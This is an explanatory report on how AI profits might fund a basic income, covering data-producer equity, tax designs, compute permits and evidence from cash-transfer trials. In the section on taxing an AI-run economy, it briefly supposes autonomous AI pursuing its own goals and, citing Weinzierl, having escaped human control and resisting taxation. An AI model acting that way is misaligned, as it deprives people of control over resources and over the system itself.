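An exhibit in the lawsuit over pirated books also revealed a more ambitious plan from inside Anthropic. RadicalxChange, a group that campaigns for new kinds of markets and democratic institutions, describes it in *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026). The exhibit is a memo called "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers", which circulated among Anthropic's leaders in the summer of 2021, a few months after they founded the company.

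The memo proposed treating a trained model as a kind of company. The people who supplied the data would own equity in proportion to their contribution and receive a fraction of the model's profits. The memo called this "a sort of 'guaranteed basic capital' for the machine age". Companies would grant the equity voluntarily at first, and it would later become a norm and finally a legal right.

It is not clear who wrote the memo. RadicalxChange's *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity* (March 2026) credited it to Amodei. The group's later essay says that the author is unknown and that Amodei, his co-founder Chris Olah and the researcher Andy Jones wrote notes in the margins. The later account is more specific and probably more reliable. According to it, Amodei noted that this arrangement might come about by itself, but only after "a bunch of hatred, threats, and mutual acrimony",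 and that the plan was meant to skip that stage. He also worried about collective action problems and "blunt government action".

The notes show that Amodei took the idea seriously in 2021, but not that Anthropic ever adopted it. RadicalxChange says that no AI company has built or publicly proposed such a scheme. A company that gave away part of its profits would be at a disadvantage against rivals that trained on the same material for free.

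RadicalxChange wants to solve this by letting creators bargain together. Writers who agree on a price might break the laws against price-fixing. Congress exempted farm cooperatives from those laws in 1922, and a similar exemption would let creators negotiate jointly with large AI developers and go to binding arbitration if the talks failed. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) also argues for such coalitions and warns that without them the supply of new information could collapse.

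Unlike farmers, who can refuse to deliver their milk, writers cannot take back text that a developer has already copied. Their bargaining power would come mainly from new work, and a developer might be able to train on that lawfully after buying a single copy. An exemption would help creators much more if courts or Congress also required permission for training.

The equity could be worth very little. If a model made $1 billion in profit and contributors owned a tenth of it, a 70,000-word novel out of ten trillion words of training data would earn its author 70 cents. Counting good prose a hundred times more heavily would raise this to at most $70. Newer models also replace old ones quickly, so the shares might pay for only a year or two unless they carried over to the next model. If contributors could sell their shares, a few investors might end up with them, as happened in Russia. RadicalxChange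 cites this risk as its reason for not giving the general public's stake in AI to individuals, but it applies to individual contributors too.

Equity makes more sense where a small group supplies data of obvious value. In an essay for the *Yale Law Journal Forum*, Ajunwa suggests that the law could treat data about workers as their capital stake in the automation of their workplace. Suppose a parcel firm uses records of 5,000 drivers' routes to build a self-driving system that saves it $50 million a year. A 10% stake in those savings would pay each driver $1,000 a year. The firm already knows who the drivers are and how to pay them, so it wouldn't have to trace anonymous authors. But the payment would replace only a small part of a lost wage, and drivers at firms that bought the finished system would get nothing.

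### What if models make their own data?

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026), for example, combined educational web pages with AI rewrites of the same pages as maths problems, tables, tutorials, and questions and answers. If a developer added three AI-written words for every human word and paid only for the human ones, the novelist's $23 would fall to about $6, even though all of the text was based on people's work.

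Vincent would close this loophole by making artificial data carry the same obligations as the data and models it came from. Furendal similarly concludes that if the original data belonged to everyone, then arguably so does whatever models later produce from it. This reasoning supports a collective claim, but an individual's share would be almost impossible to trace through several generations of models.

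In 2024 Furendal could also point to research suggesting that models get worse when they learn from other models' output. This decline would have kept human writing scarce and valuable. The risk is greatest when developers train on that output indiscriminately, and they can avoid much of the decline by filtering the output or mixing it with human writing.

Models can also learn by practising. A model might attempt a million mathematical problems, keep the proofs that a computer program verifies and train on those. It first needs human writing to learn language and mathematics, but much of what it learns afterwards comes from compute and the program that checks its answers. The more models learn this way, the less of their value anyone can credit to the bookkeeper's forum posts. Her claim as a contributor could be weakest under full automation, when she would most need the money. Van Parijs's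 argument from common inheritance would hold up better, because it does not depend on who wrote a model's training text.

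## How large a basic income could AI pay for, and through which taxes?

Most of the payments described so far would not let the Ohio family live without wages. The dividend under the Sanders bill, for example, came to about $1,030 a person a year at best. Campaigners for a basic income often want closer to $1,000 a month.

### The cost of $1,000 a month

Paying $12,000 a year to each of 340 million Americans would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, or about 13% of US annual output of roughly $31 trillion. The Ohio household would receive $36,000. To cover that cost, a public wealth fund that paid out 5% of its value each year would need about $82 trillion of assets, almost twelve times what Sanders expects his fund to hold. AI profits are far too small today to pay for this. If Nvidia earned its latest quarterly profit of $65.3 billion every quarter and gave it all away, each person would get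 about $770 a year.

Dynan and colleagues considered a slightly larger payment of $15,000, which is just below the poverty line for a single person. It would cost over $5 trillion a year, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. A $12,000 payment would cost about four-fifths of that. But $12,000 is only about half the average Social Security retirement benefit, so abolishing existing programmes to pay for it would make many pensioners poorer. Dynan and colleagues cite research finding that such a swap would move money towards childless adults who are neither old nor disabled.

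The full cost overstates how much money would move from some people to others, because most people would both pay the taxes and receive the basic income. If a family pays $20,000 more in tax and gets $36,000, only $16,000 comes from other people. But the government would still have to collect the whole $4.1 trillion, and high tax rates can change what people do even if they get the money back.

### Growth and indexing

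Growth makes a fixed payment easier to afford. If output doubled, $12,000 each in today's prices would cost 6.5% of output instead of 13%. At 2% growth a year, doubling takes 35 years, and at 10% it takes about seven.

In the harshest scenario that Dynan and colleagues studied, AI leaves the economy 35% larger after 30 years than it would otherwise be, and owners of capital receive all the extra income. Funding a basic income worth 13% of output from that extra income alone would require taxing it at about 50%. A rate of about 22% would be enough if the payment rose only with prices and the economy would have grown by two-thirds over those 30 years without AI. Dynan and colleagues estimate that present law would tax such income at about 15%.

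The size of the payment over time therefore depends heavily on its index. Growiec and colleagues warn that a fixed payment would quickly become irrelevant in a growing economy, and consider linking it to output or to capital. The table shows what would happen to a $12,000 payment if output doubled, capital's share of income rose from 40% to 80%, and the population stayed the same.

| Payment rises with | New payment, in today's prices | Cost as a share of output |
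|---|---|---|
| Prices | $12,000 | 6.5% |
| Total wages | $8,000 | 4.3% |
| Output | $24,000 | 13% |
| Capital income | $48,000 | 26% |

If the payment were linked to capital income, a 32.5% tax on that income would cover the cost both before and after the change, so Congress would not have to keep raising the rate. Linking it to wages would cut the payment just as people came to rely on it.

Existing benefits have a similar problem. Social Security sets new pensions according to wages but afterwards raises them only with prices, so pensioners fall behind when the economy grows quickly. In the mildest scenario, Dynan and colleagues estimate that AI would lower federal debt by 39% of GDP after 30 years. About 30 of those percentage points come from spending on benefits and services growing more slowly than the economy. If Congress let that spending keep pace, most of the debt reduction would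 disappear, leaving little for a new basic income.

### How capable would AI have to be?

Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calculated how productive AI would have to become before the public's share of its earnings could fund a basic income. In the model, machines do some tasks and people do the rest. As AI makes the machines more productive, a larger share of income goes to capital. The government can afford the basic income when:

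Θ × (1 − c) × R ≥ B/Y

R is capital's share of national income, and c is the part of capital income spent on running costs such as compute, energy and safety. Θ is the fraction of the remainder that the government captures through taxes or ownership. B/Y is the cost of the basic income as a share of output.

Nayebi's main calculation makes these assumptions:

- Each adult receives $12,000 a year, which costs 11% of GDP because children receive nothing.
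- The government captures 14.5%, an estimate of the effective federal tax rate on corporate income.
- Running costs take 60%, a figure based on outside estimates of OpenAI's margins.
- Machines can do 42% of tasks, and AI creates no new kinds of work.

On these assumptions, Nayebi finds that AI would have to make machines about 5.6 times as productive at their tasks as before AI. If the government captured a third of the income instead, 3.2 times would be enough. A smaller programme costing 5% of GDP would require 3.3 times at today's rate of capture.

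The 5.6 figure cannot be right. If running costs take 60% and the government captures 14.5% of the rest, it gets 5.8 cents from each dollar of capital income. To raise 11% of GDP, capital income would have to be about 190% of GDP. Nayebi's formula allows this because it holds the ratio of capital to output fixed while AI improves, so capital's share can exceed 100%.

With this correction, the model gives a stronger result than the one Nayebi reports. At today's rate of capture, no improvement in AI could pay for the programme, because the government would collect at most 5.8% of GDP even if capital earned all income. The government would have to capture at least 27.5% of capital income. If it captured a third, it could pay for the programme once capital's share of income reached 83%, about twice the top of its historical range.

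The 60% deduction for running costs is the weakest assumption, because the model takes the figure from one young company and applies it to capital income from the whole automated economy. Without that deduction, today's rate of capture would be enough once capital earned 76% of income.

Nayebi also finds that monopoly makes a basic income easier to fund, because a monopolist's high profits give the government more to tax. The paper does not recommend monopoly on these grounds. If competition from open weights lowered prices, the government would need to collect the money from customers or the firms that used the AI.

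### Taxing what people consume

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, divide the future into two stages that need different taxes. In the first, AI replaces most work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, autonomous AI systems use a growing share of resources for their own purposes.

Taxes on wages fail in the first stage. If labour's share of income is L, the most that a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, is:

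L / (1 + εL)

Here ε measures how strongly working hours respond to after-tax pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is about 46% of output when labour earns 60% of income, but only 9.5% when it earns 10%. American governments now collect about 25% of GDP in taxes of all kinds.

Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes instead, because these do not penalize saving. With a 25% consumption tax, someone with $100 can buy $80 of goods today. If she invests the money at 7% and spends $107 next year, she can buy $85.60 of goods, which is 7% more. A tax on her $7 return would reduce her gain from waiting. In effect, the consumption tax takes a fifth of people's wages and a fifth of the wealth they already own, but does not lower the rate of return on new investment. A pensioner would also pay it when she spent her savings, even if she had already paid income tax on the wages she saved.

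A consumption tax of 37.5% could replace all existing American taxes, by Korinek and Lockwood's rough calculation. The same method gives about 57% if the tax also had to fund $12,000 for everyone, so the basic income alone would need about 19.5%. If the Ohio family bought $60,000 of goods a year, they would pay $11,700 in extra tax and receive $36,000. A family of three would gain unless it spent more than about $185,000 a year.

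Someone with a $10 billion fortune who spent $20 million a year would pay $3.9 million in tax, or 0.04% of the fortune. In Korinek and Lockwood's theory, this is acceptable because the tax will apply to the rest when somebody spends it. But people value wealth for more than what they can consume. Someone worried about domination would object that the owner of an unspent fortune can still use it to gain control of companies and political influence.

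If there were no labour at all, the best policy in theory would be to raise the consumption tax without limit until equal payments from the state determine what everyone can buy. No real government could do this, because people would buy untaxed goods, trade informally or make more things at home. Once evasion limits the consumption tax, Korinek and Lockwood would add a tax on capital income, even though it discourages some investment.

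### Harvesting an economy run by AI

A consumption tax would raise little if AI systems reinvested most of what they produced or spent it on their own goals. Korinek and Lockwood model this second stage with an AI entity that owns all the capital. People live entirely on what the government takes from it, so the government must choose between taking more now and leaving more capital to grow and be taxed later.

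The best tax rate in their simplest case is:

τ = 1 − β

β is the human discount factor, which says how much people value a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now. If it is 0.96, the rate is 4% a year. The tax applies to the whole stock of capital and not just to its profits.

Suppose the AI's capital grows in a year from $100 trillion to $120 trillion, after the AI's spending on its own purposes. A 4% tax would raise $4.8 trillion, or about $14,000 for each American, and leave $115.2 trillion to grow. The 4% rate comes from a simple case in which people are fairly willing to wait for higher consumption. Under what Korinek and Lockwood consider more realistic preferences, with the same 20% growth, the best rate is about 11%. That would pay each American about $39,000 in the first year, but the capital would grow by only 6.8% a year instead of 15.2%, so after 14 years the 4%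 tax would be paying more each year.

Commenting on an earlier draft in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, the economist Matthew Weinzierl (2025) doubted that such a tax would mean much if AI had escaped human control, and asked why the AI would let people tax it. The calculation is more useful if a few people own the AI and already consume all they want, or if a charity or government runs it for everyone's benefit. Korinek and Lockwood say their result covers these cases too.

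If people remained in charge, Weinzierl would worry less about taxing capital. Most countries already tax it, and Weinzierl thinks taxing owners helps people accept the economic system as legitimate. That legitimacy may be worth more than the investment the tax discourages. A very productive economy could also do without some investment.

Weinzierl disagrees with Korinek and Lockwood mainly about how to spend the money. They would pay everyone a basic income, but Weinzierl suspects that this would not be enough to help people adjust to losing their careers, and suggests large subsidies for work. These could support jobs that pay badly now but give people a sense of purpose.

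A percentage subsidy would not help much if AI had driven wages close to zero. If the bookkeeper could charge only $2 for a set of accounts, even a 400% subsidy would bring her fee to $10. The government would have to pay her a fixed amount per hour, which is close to giving her a public job. Many Americans might prefer that to a basic income. In a survey of 12,000 people cited by Dynan and colleagues, 39% wanted guaranteed public jobs in a world where robots did almost all paid work, and 31% wanted a monthly payment to every adult.

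Korinek and Lockwood reply that the state should reward people for working only if work has benefits that workers overlook or that go to others. Dynan and colleagues describe an experiment in a refugee camp in which two-thirds of the people given jobs were willing to give up cash payments and work temporarily for free. Those workers did not overlook the benefits of work. Their willingness is a reason to make work available, but not to pay people extra for choosing it.

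### Comparing the taxes

How much a tax harms investment depends on whether it falls on the normal return, which is the minimum investors need to make a project worthwhile, or on rent, which is anything earned above that. If investors need 8% and a data centre earns 10%, a 30% tax on all the earnings leaves 7%, so nobody builds it. A tax on only the two percentage points of rent would leave investors with more than 8%, even at a very high rate.

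A cash-flow tax can separate the two. The government lets a company deduct the full cost of an investment at once, then taxes everything the investment brings in. It therefore shares both the costs and the returns, as a part-owner would, and a project that earned 10% before the tax still earns 10% after it. In practice, it is hard to tell whether a high profit is rent or a reward for taking a risk.

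Growiec and colleagues compared the main proposals by how much each would reduce inequality if the government shared the revenue equally. The last column gives their results for full automation.

| Tax on | Ways to avoid it | Effect on investment | Effect on income inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Run open weights privately, or bill for something else | Small if only households pay, larger if businesses do | None in the long run |
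| Compute | Build data centres abroad or hide chips | Discourages new data centres | Reduces it |
| Robots | Describe them as ordinary machinery | Discourages automation | Reduces it |
| Capital income | Move profits abroad or avoid selling shares | Discourages saving, unless the tax falls only on rent | Reduces it |
| Land | Understate its value | Almost none, because the supply is fixed | Reduces it, but less reliably |
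| Energy | Move abroad or use more efficient chips | Raises running costs | Reduces it, but less reliably |
| Consumption | Trade informally or spend abroad | Small | Reduces it, but less than a capital tax |

*Token Taxes*, by Irwin, Wu and Barez, favours a charge on each use of an AI model, collected at the point of sale. A country could then tax its residents' use of AI even if the data centre were elsewhere. Growiec and colleagues rank this tax last because they expect hardware owners, not software owners, to eventually earn nearly all the income. They accept that at first it could reduce inequality more than a capital tax, since so few people own AI software. The tax would remain useful for longer if software companies kept their market power.

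A fixed charge per token would soon become too high or too low. If a million tokens cost $10, a charge of $1 per million is a 10% tax, but if the price falls to 10 cents, the same charge is ten times the price. A tax set as a percentage of the price would avoid this.

Korinek and Lockwood would exempt business customers so that the tax doesn't discourage firms from using AI. But businesses provide about 80% of Anthropic's revenue. A 20% tax on the rest would raise about $1.3 billion a year at the company's 2026 revenue pace, or less than $4 per American. A general consumption tax would reach much more of AI's value, because the businesses' own customers would also pay it.

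**Compute and robots.** Korinek and Lockwood would mostly keep taxes on chips and robots for the second stage, because these are capital that somebody has to pay to build. Growiec and colleagues like these taxes better because the tax bases should keep growing. If American data centres held $5 trillion of taxable equipment, a 2% tax would raise $100 billion a year, or $294 a person.

**Capital income.** Some in industry support taxing capital more. Fortune (2026) reported that the investor Vinod Khosla wants higher taxes on capital and no income tax on people who earn less than $100,000. OpenAI's April 2026 plan would shift taxes from payrolls to capital gains, according to Small (2026), in *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss*. Either change would help the bookkeeper while she still had a job. Once she lost it, she would gain only if the government paid her some of the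 revenue.

A higher rate may also miss much of the gain from AI, because American shareholders owe capital gains tax only when they sell. If they keep their shares until they die, their heirs can sell without paying tax on the earlier rise in value. Dynan and colleagues estimate that these rules cut the effective tax rate on wealthy households' capital gains to about 9%, a third of the average rate those households pay on income. They quote the law professor Zachary Liscow, who would end the exemption at death and raise existing tax rates instead of creating a wealth tax.

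Landowners can't move land abroad to avoid a tax, and taxing its unimproved value doesn't reduce its supply. But natural resources earn less than 5% of national income, according to Trammell and Patel. Even if the government took all of that income, it could pay each American at most about $4,600 a year. AI could raise natural resources' share of income by making good sites scarcer.

Data centres' energy use is easy to tax because they already have electricity meters. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year would use about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, so a tax of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would raise about $440 million, or $1.29 per American. Paying every American $12,000 a year would take the revenue from more than 9,000 such data centres. The tax could still be worth having if it reduced pollution.

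### Does an equal payment reduce inequality by itself?

A basic income alone reduces inequality as Growiec and colleagues measure it, so they are wrong to claim that it has no effect and that only the taxes behind it matter. They divide each person's income by the average and calculate the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. An equal payment leaves the gaps in dollars unchanged but raises the average, so the gaps become smaller relative to it.

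Suppose one person earns $20,000 and another earns $180,000. Their incomes are 0.2 and 1.8 times the average, and the variance of these ratios is 0.64. If each receives another $12,000, the poorer person's income rises by 60% and the richer person's by less than 7%. Their incomes are then about 0.29 and 1.71 times the new average, so the variance falls to 0.51 and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.40 to 0.36.

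If the government printed the money and the economy produced no additional goods, prices would rise by about 12%. The poorer person could then buy what $28,600 used to buy, and the richer person what $171,400 used to buy. Inflation would work like a flat tax of about 11% on everyone's original income. A tax aimed at concentrated income would reduce inequality by more than a flat tax, so the correction doesn't change the ranking in the table.

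### Selling permits to build compute and robots

A government could also charge companies before they build. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) proposes this in "Plan A", a scenario that it recommends rather than predicts. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Countries cap the production of compute and robots, confine AI-run industry to special zones and auction tradable permits to companies. The US government pays most of its permit revenue to American adults as a Citizen's Dividend.

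The revenue would come from the scarcity the cap creates. If a chip costs $30,000 to make and run over its lifetime, including a normal return, and earns $50,000, companies will bid up to $20,000 for a permit. Ten million permits would raise $200 billion, or about $590 for each American. If AI became so useful that each chip earned $500,000, a permit could sell for $470,000 and the payment would rise to about $13,800 a person.

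The scenario's dividend is far larger than this. It starts at $45,000 a person in 2032 and reaches $1 million by 2035, according to Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, governments use the permits to hold growth to one doubling a year, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37.

Paying $1 million to each of about 270 million adults would cost $270 trillion, nearly nine times today's US output. If the dividend took half of output, the economy would have to double about four times. That would take four years at the scenario's maximum speed of one doubling a year, and well over a century at 2% annual growth. The dividend also rises 22-fold from 2032 to 2035, while an economy doubling every year would grow only eightfold, so permit fees would have to take almost three times as large a share of output in 2035 as in 2032.

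Growiec and colleagues consider the permits equivalent to a tax on compute and robots that funds a basic income. Ownership would stay concentrated, but they think permits would be harder to evade than the tax, because companies would pay before building and inspectors would watch the zones.

Developers could get around the cap by training AI on large numbers of ordinary consumer devices. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, Plan A would extend the permits to that hardware or redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. If only one country imposed the cap, companies could build elsewhere.

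The dividend could also distort decisions about safety. A government that needed money might restrict permits more than safety required, to raise their price, or sell more than was safe if that brought in more revenue. This temptation would be weaker if a separate body that did not handle the revenue set the cap.

### What to do before the effects are clear

Dynan and colleagues do not recommend a full basic income now. They see a case for waiting, because the government could then design its response around AI's actual effects. But economic statistics arrive late and Congress acts slowly. By then, if income had shifted to a small group of owners, those owners might be powerful enough to block a response.

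They suggest starting with policies that would be useful in several scenarios. One is a small programme that offers people who lose their jobs training and wage insurance, which temporarily replaces part of the lost pay if their new job pays less. Another is for the government to buy a modest amount of shares. It could expand both policies quickly if AI's effects were severe. If they were not, the training would still help people who lost work for other reasons, and the small fund would carry limited financial risk.

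Congress could also pass laws that take effect automatically. In their examples, help for displaced workers would begin if unemployment stayed above a set level, and share purchases would begin if capital's share of income stayed above a set level. The same method could introduce a basic income in steps. The official unemployment rate alone would be a poor trigger, because it excludes people who have given up looking for work. A rule based on the share of adults with jobs would account for them but would need to adjust for an ageing population.

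## What have cash payments and dividends done for the people who received them?

Nobody has tested a basic income paid for by AI, but governments, a Native American tribe and charities have given people regular cash without requiring them to work. Alaska's programme, the longest-running of these, has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982.

### Alaska's oil dividend

In the 1970s oil brought Alaska a windfall of nearly $900 million, which legislators quickly spent. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) reports that voters responded by creating the Permanent Fund to save some of the oil money for later residents and keep it away from politicians. The state constitution requires at least a quarter of Alaska's mineral royalties to go to the fund and forbids spending the principal.

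The Alaska Permanent Fund invests oil revenue around the world. It had grown to $91.9 billion by 2026, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). New oil revenue equaled 12.2% of the fund in 1982 but only 0.6% in 2016, so the dividend now depends much more on financial markets than on oil.

The dividend formula in state law takes 21% of the fund's total income over five years and sets aside half of that for residents. If the fund earned $4 billion a year, the five-year total would be $20 billion and the dividends would come to $2.1 billion, or $3,500 for each of 600,000 people. Children receive the same as adults, and newcomers qualify after about a year.

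Nearly every Alaskan gets the dividend, so Jones and Marinescu could not compare recipients with other Alaskans. They built a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted mixture of other states that had resembled the real one before 1982, and compared the two after that. The dividend had no detectable effect on the share of people with jobs. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. The new part-timers may include both people who cut their hours and people who had not been working.

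Studies of lottery winners suggest that a payment the size of Alaska's dividend should have lowered employment by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think that spending the dividend created local jobs, offsetting the drop from people choosing to work less. This explanation fits their results by industry, where employment seemed to fall in businesses that sell outside Alaska but hardly changed in those that depend on local customers. The evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from one state with an unusual economy, and oil prices crashed four years after the payments began.

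In a 2017 survey, 40% of Alaskans said the dividends had made a great deal or quite a bit of difference to their lives, and 20% said they had made none. More thought the dividends encouraged work (21%) than discouraged it (16%).

### How politicians cut the dividend

Alaska followed its dividend formula for more than 30 years, and the dividend reached $2,072 in 2015. A collapse in oil prices left the state with a large budget deficit, and in June 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, cutting it from roughly $2,050 to $1,022 a person.

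Bill Wielechowski, a Democratic state senator, and two Republican former legislators sued, arguing that the law made the payment automatic and so left the governor nothing to veto. In August 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled unanimously against them, holding that legislators must approve the money every year, as they do for other programmes, and that the governor may veto it. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but does not guarantee a dividend.

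A 2018 law limited what Alaska could withdraw from its Permanent Fund each year, eventually to 5% of the fund's average value, but did not say how much of that should go to residents. Legislators have argued about the amount ever since. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore the full dividend. He then made deep cuts to the state university and other services, and faced a recall campaign. The dividend was $992 in 2020 and $3,284 in 2022, when oil prices were high and the sum included an energy payment.

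In 2026 Alaska's legislature set the dividend at $1,000 and added $200 of energy relief, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The basic dividend cost just under $600 million. That is about 15% of the $4.0 billion the state took from the fund's earnings for its 2027 budget and dividend, according to Alaska News' *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year* (2026). The fund now provides about two-thirds of the state revenue that legislators can spend freely.

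Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax, so cutting the dividend takes the place of a tax. In *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*, Keithley argues that the cuts make it harder for middle- and lower-income families to pay their bills. A family of three that loses $2,500 a person loses $7,500, which is 15% of a $50,000 income but 1.5% of a $500,000 income. But legislators can point out that poorer families also rely on the schools and health care that the savings pay for.

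### Casino payments to the Eastern Cherokee

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino in North Carolina in 1997 and shares half of the profits equally among its members. In the early years each adult received about $4,000 a year. The tribe holds children's payments in trust until they grow up.

By chance, researchers had been following 1,420 local children, about a quarter of them Native American, since 1993. The economist Randall Akee and colleagues (2010) compared Cherokee children with their non-Native neighbours. They also compared children by how much of their youth they had spent in households receiving the money. Among the poorest families, an extra $4,000 a year led to about one more year of schooling by age 21 and made 16- and 17-year-olds 22% less likely to commit a minor crime. The parents did not work less.

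The money also did some harm. The public health researcher Tim Bruckner and colleagues (2011) found that accidental deaths among the Cherokee rose in the months when the tribe made large payments. Smaller, more frequent payments might have reduced that risk.

### $1,000 a month in Texas and Illinois

Sam Altman backed the most detailed American trial because he thought people might need a basic income if AI replaced their jobs. OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million participants received, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. The research group OpenResearch led the trial, and two charities made the payments.

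Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues studied how cash payments affected work in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024, revised January 2026). Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had an average household income of about $29,900. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 randomly chosen participants received $1,000 a month and the other 2,000 received $50. Over 95% of each group answered the main surveys.

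The larger payment reduced the share of people in paid work by 4.1 percentage points. On average, recipients worked 1.3 to 1.5 fewer hours a week than the control group and earned about $1,800 less a year. Their partners also worked fewer hours. For every extra dollar a household received, it earned 28 cents less, which left it 72 cents better off before tax.

Recipients used the time mainly for leisure. The trial found no increase in time spent on childcare or exercise, and no significant effect on education overall. *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School*, from the think tank Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, points to a difference by age. People in their 20s worked a little under two hours less a week and spent more than half of that time on education, while those over 30 showed no detectable change in employment. If the younger recipients later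 earn more, the three-year results understate the benefits, but Vivalt and colleagues found no significant increase in degrees or years of study even in this group.

Recipients spent $67 a month more than the control group on food, $52 more on rent and $50 more on transport, according to Truthout's *Largest Study on Guaranteed Basic Income Proves Transformative for Participants*. They also gave about 26% more to other people. But they saved little, and their debts grew by $1,000 to $2,000 more than the control group's. Their well-being improved in the first year, then fell back to the control group's level.

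### What smaller American pilots add

American cities and charities have run smaller pilots. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026), of the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, counted at least 122 between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 that assigned people at random and published employment results, the payments raised the share of recipients who were working by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

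Only four of those 30 pilots paid at least 500 people, and a simple average counts small pilots as much as large ones. If nine pilots with 50 recipients each found a 2-point rise and one with 1,000 recipients found a 4-point fall, the average pilot would show a rise of 1.4 points, but the average recipient would show a fall of about 2.1. Small pilots are also more likely to show large effects by chance. Results on work are less encouraging in the larger trials. Vivalt and colleagues note that payments of about $450 a month in Compton, California, moderately reduced recipients' other income, while $400 a month in Chelsea, Massachusetts, had no significant effect on employment.

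The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) is more positive, arguing from over 40 pilots that cash strengthens employment. The group campaigns for guaranteed income, and its review includes participants' own reports and studies without random assignment. Many pilots began during the pandemic, when jobs were scarce, so some recipients would have found work later even without the money.

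### €1,200 a month in Germany

In a German trial that began in 2021, the charity Mein Grundeinkommen ("My Basic Income") paid people €1,200 a month for three years. More than two million people applied. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) compared 107 recipients with 1,580 similar people who did not get the payments. All were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and had modest incomes at the start.

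Recipients were almost exactly as likely as the control group to have a job. About 3% moved to part-time work, and recipients' average working week was 1.3 hours shorter, though both changes were small enough to have occurred by chance. The lower earnings would have reduced taxes and social insurance contributions by about €90 a month per recipient, or 7.5% of the payment.

These results look very different from the American ones, but the table shows that the effects on work may be similar.

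| | Texas and Illinois | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| People who received the larger payment | 1,000 | 107 |
| Typical household at the start | Three people | One person |
| Change in the share in work | −4.1 percentage points | −0.3 points, with a margin of error of about 5 |
| Change in weekly hours | −1.3 to −1.5 | −1.3, not statistically significant |
| Change in well-being | Better in the first year only | Better throughout and 18 months afterwards |

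Working hours fell by about the same amount in both countries. The German trial was too small to rule out a fall in employment as large as the one in the American trial, so it does not show that a basic income leaves employment unchanged.

The effects on well-being differ much more. The March 2026 update of *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reported that the payments improved mental health by 0.31 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile. Recipients felt more in control of their lives, slept more and spent an extra 1.3 hours a week with friends. They saved about a third of the money. On a combined measure of mental health and well-being, an average of 91% of the improvement remained in surveys 6 and 18 months after the payments stopped.

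Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the German payments did more good because each recipient lived alone and controlled all the money, while most Americans shared theirs with a household. Germans also had health insurance and a stronger welfare state. Recruitment may also have mattered. The Germans knew they were applying for €1,200 a month, and about half supported basic income, so winners may have been unusually pleased and losers disappointed. The American letters promised only "$50 or more". Bohmann and colleagues doubt that disappointment explains their results, but too few people provided hair samples to check the survey answers against a physical measure of stress.

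### Finland and Kenya

Finland tested whether a basic income would encourage unemployed people to take jobs. In 2017 and 2018 the government paid €560 a month to 2,000 randomly chosen people who had been receiving basic unemployment benefits. The payment was close to their old benefit, but they could keep it if they found work. Jouko Verho, Kari Hämäläinen and Ohto Kanninen (2022) found no effect on employment in the first year, even though recipients kept much more of any wage they earned. In the second year recipients worked about six days more than the control group, but the government had tightened the rules for unemployment benefits by then, so the basic income may not have been the cause.

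Recipients rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 in the control group. But fewer than a third of the recipients answered the survey, and those who did may have been happier than the rest.

The charity GiveDirectly is running a much longer trial in rural Kenya. In 2018 it began making monthly payments to every adult in 44 villages, worth about $0.75 a day, or $274 a year, and promised to continue for 12 years. Adults in 80 other villages received the same payments for only two years, and those in another 71 received about $500 at once. A further 100 villages received nothing.

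In 2023, the economist Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues, two of whom co-founded GiveDirectly, published results from about two years after the payments began. People in the villages promised 12 years of payments did not work less overall, but they did less work for wages and more for themselves. They started more businesses, especially outside farming, and those businesses earned more. The single large payment had similar effects. The two-year monthly payments had much smaller effects, even though people in those villages had received as much money by then as people promised 12 years of payments. People with the longer promise could plan ahead, and many used savings clubs to turn small payments into larger sums to invest.

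### Did the money make people less dependent?

The republican philosophers described earlier hope that a basic income would let people refuse bad jobs. In the American trial, recipients who were out of work stayed out for an average of 8.6 months instead of 7.8. They were more likely to look for work but applied for fewer jobs, perhaps because they were choosier. The jobs they took were no better, however. Vivalt and colleagues asked about pay, benefits, training, stability and daily working conditions, and could rule out even small improvements in overall job quality.

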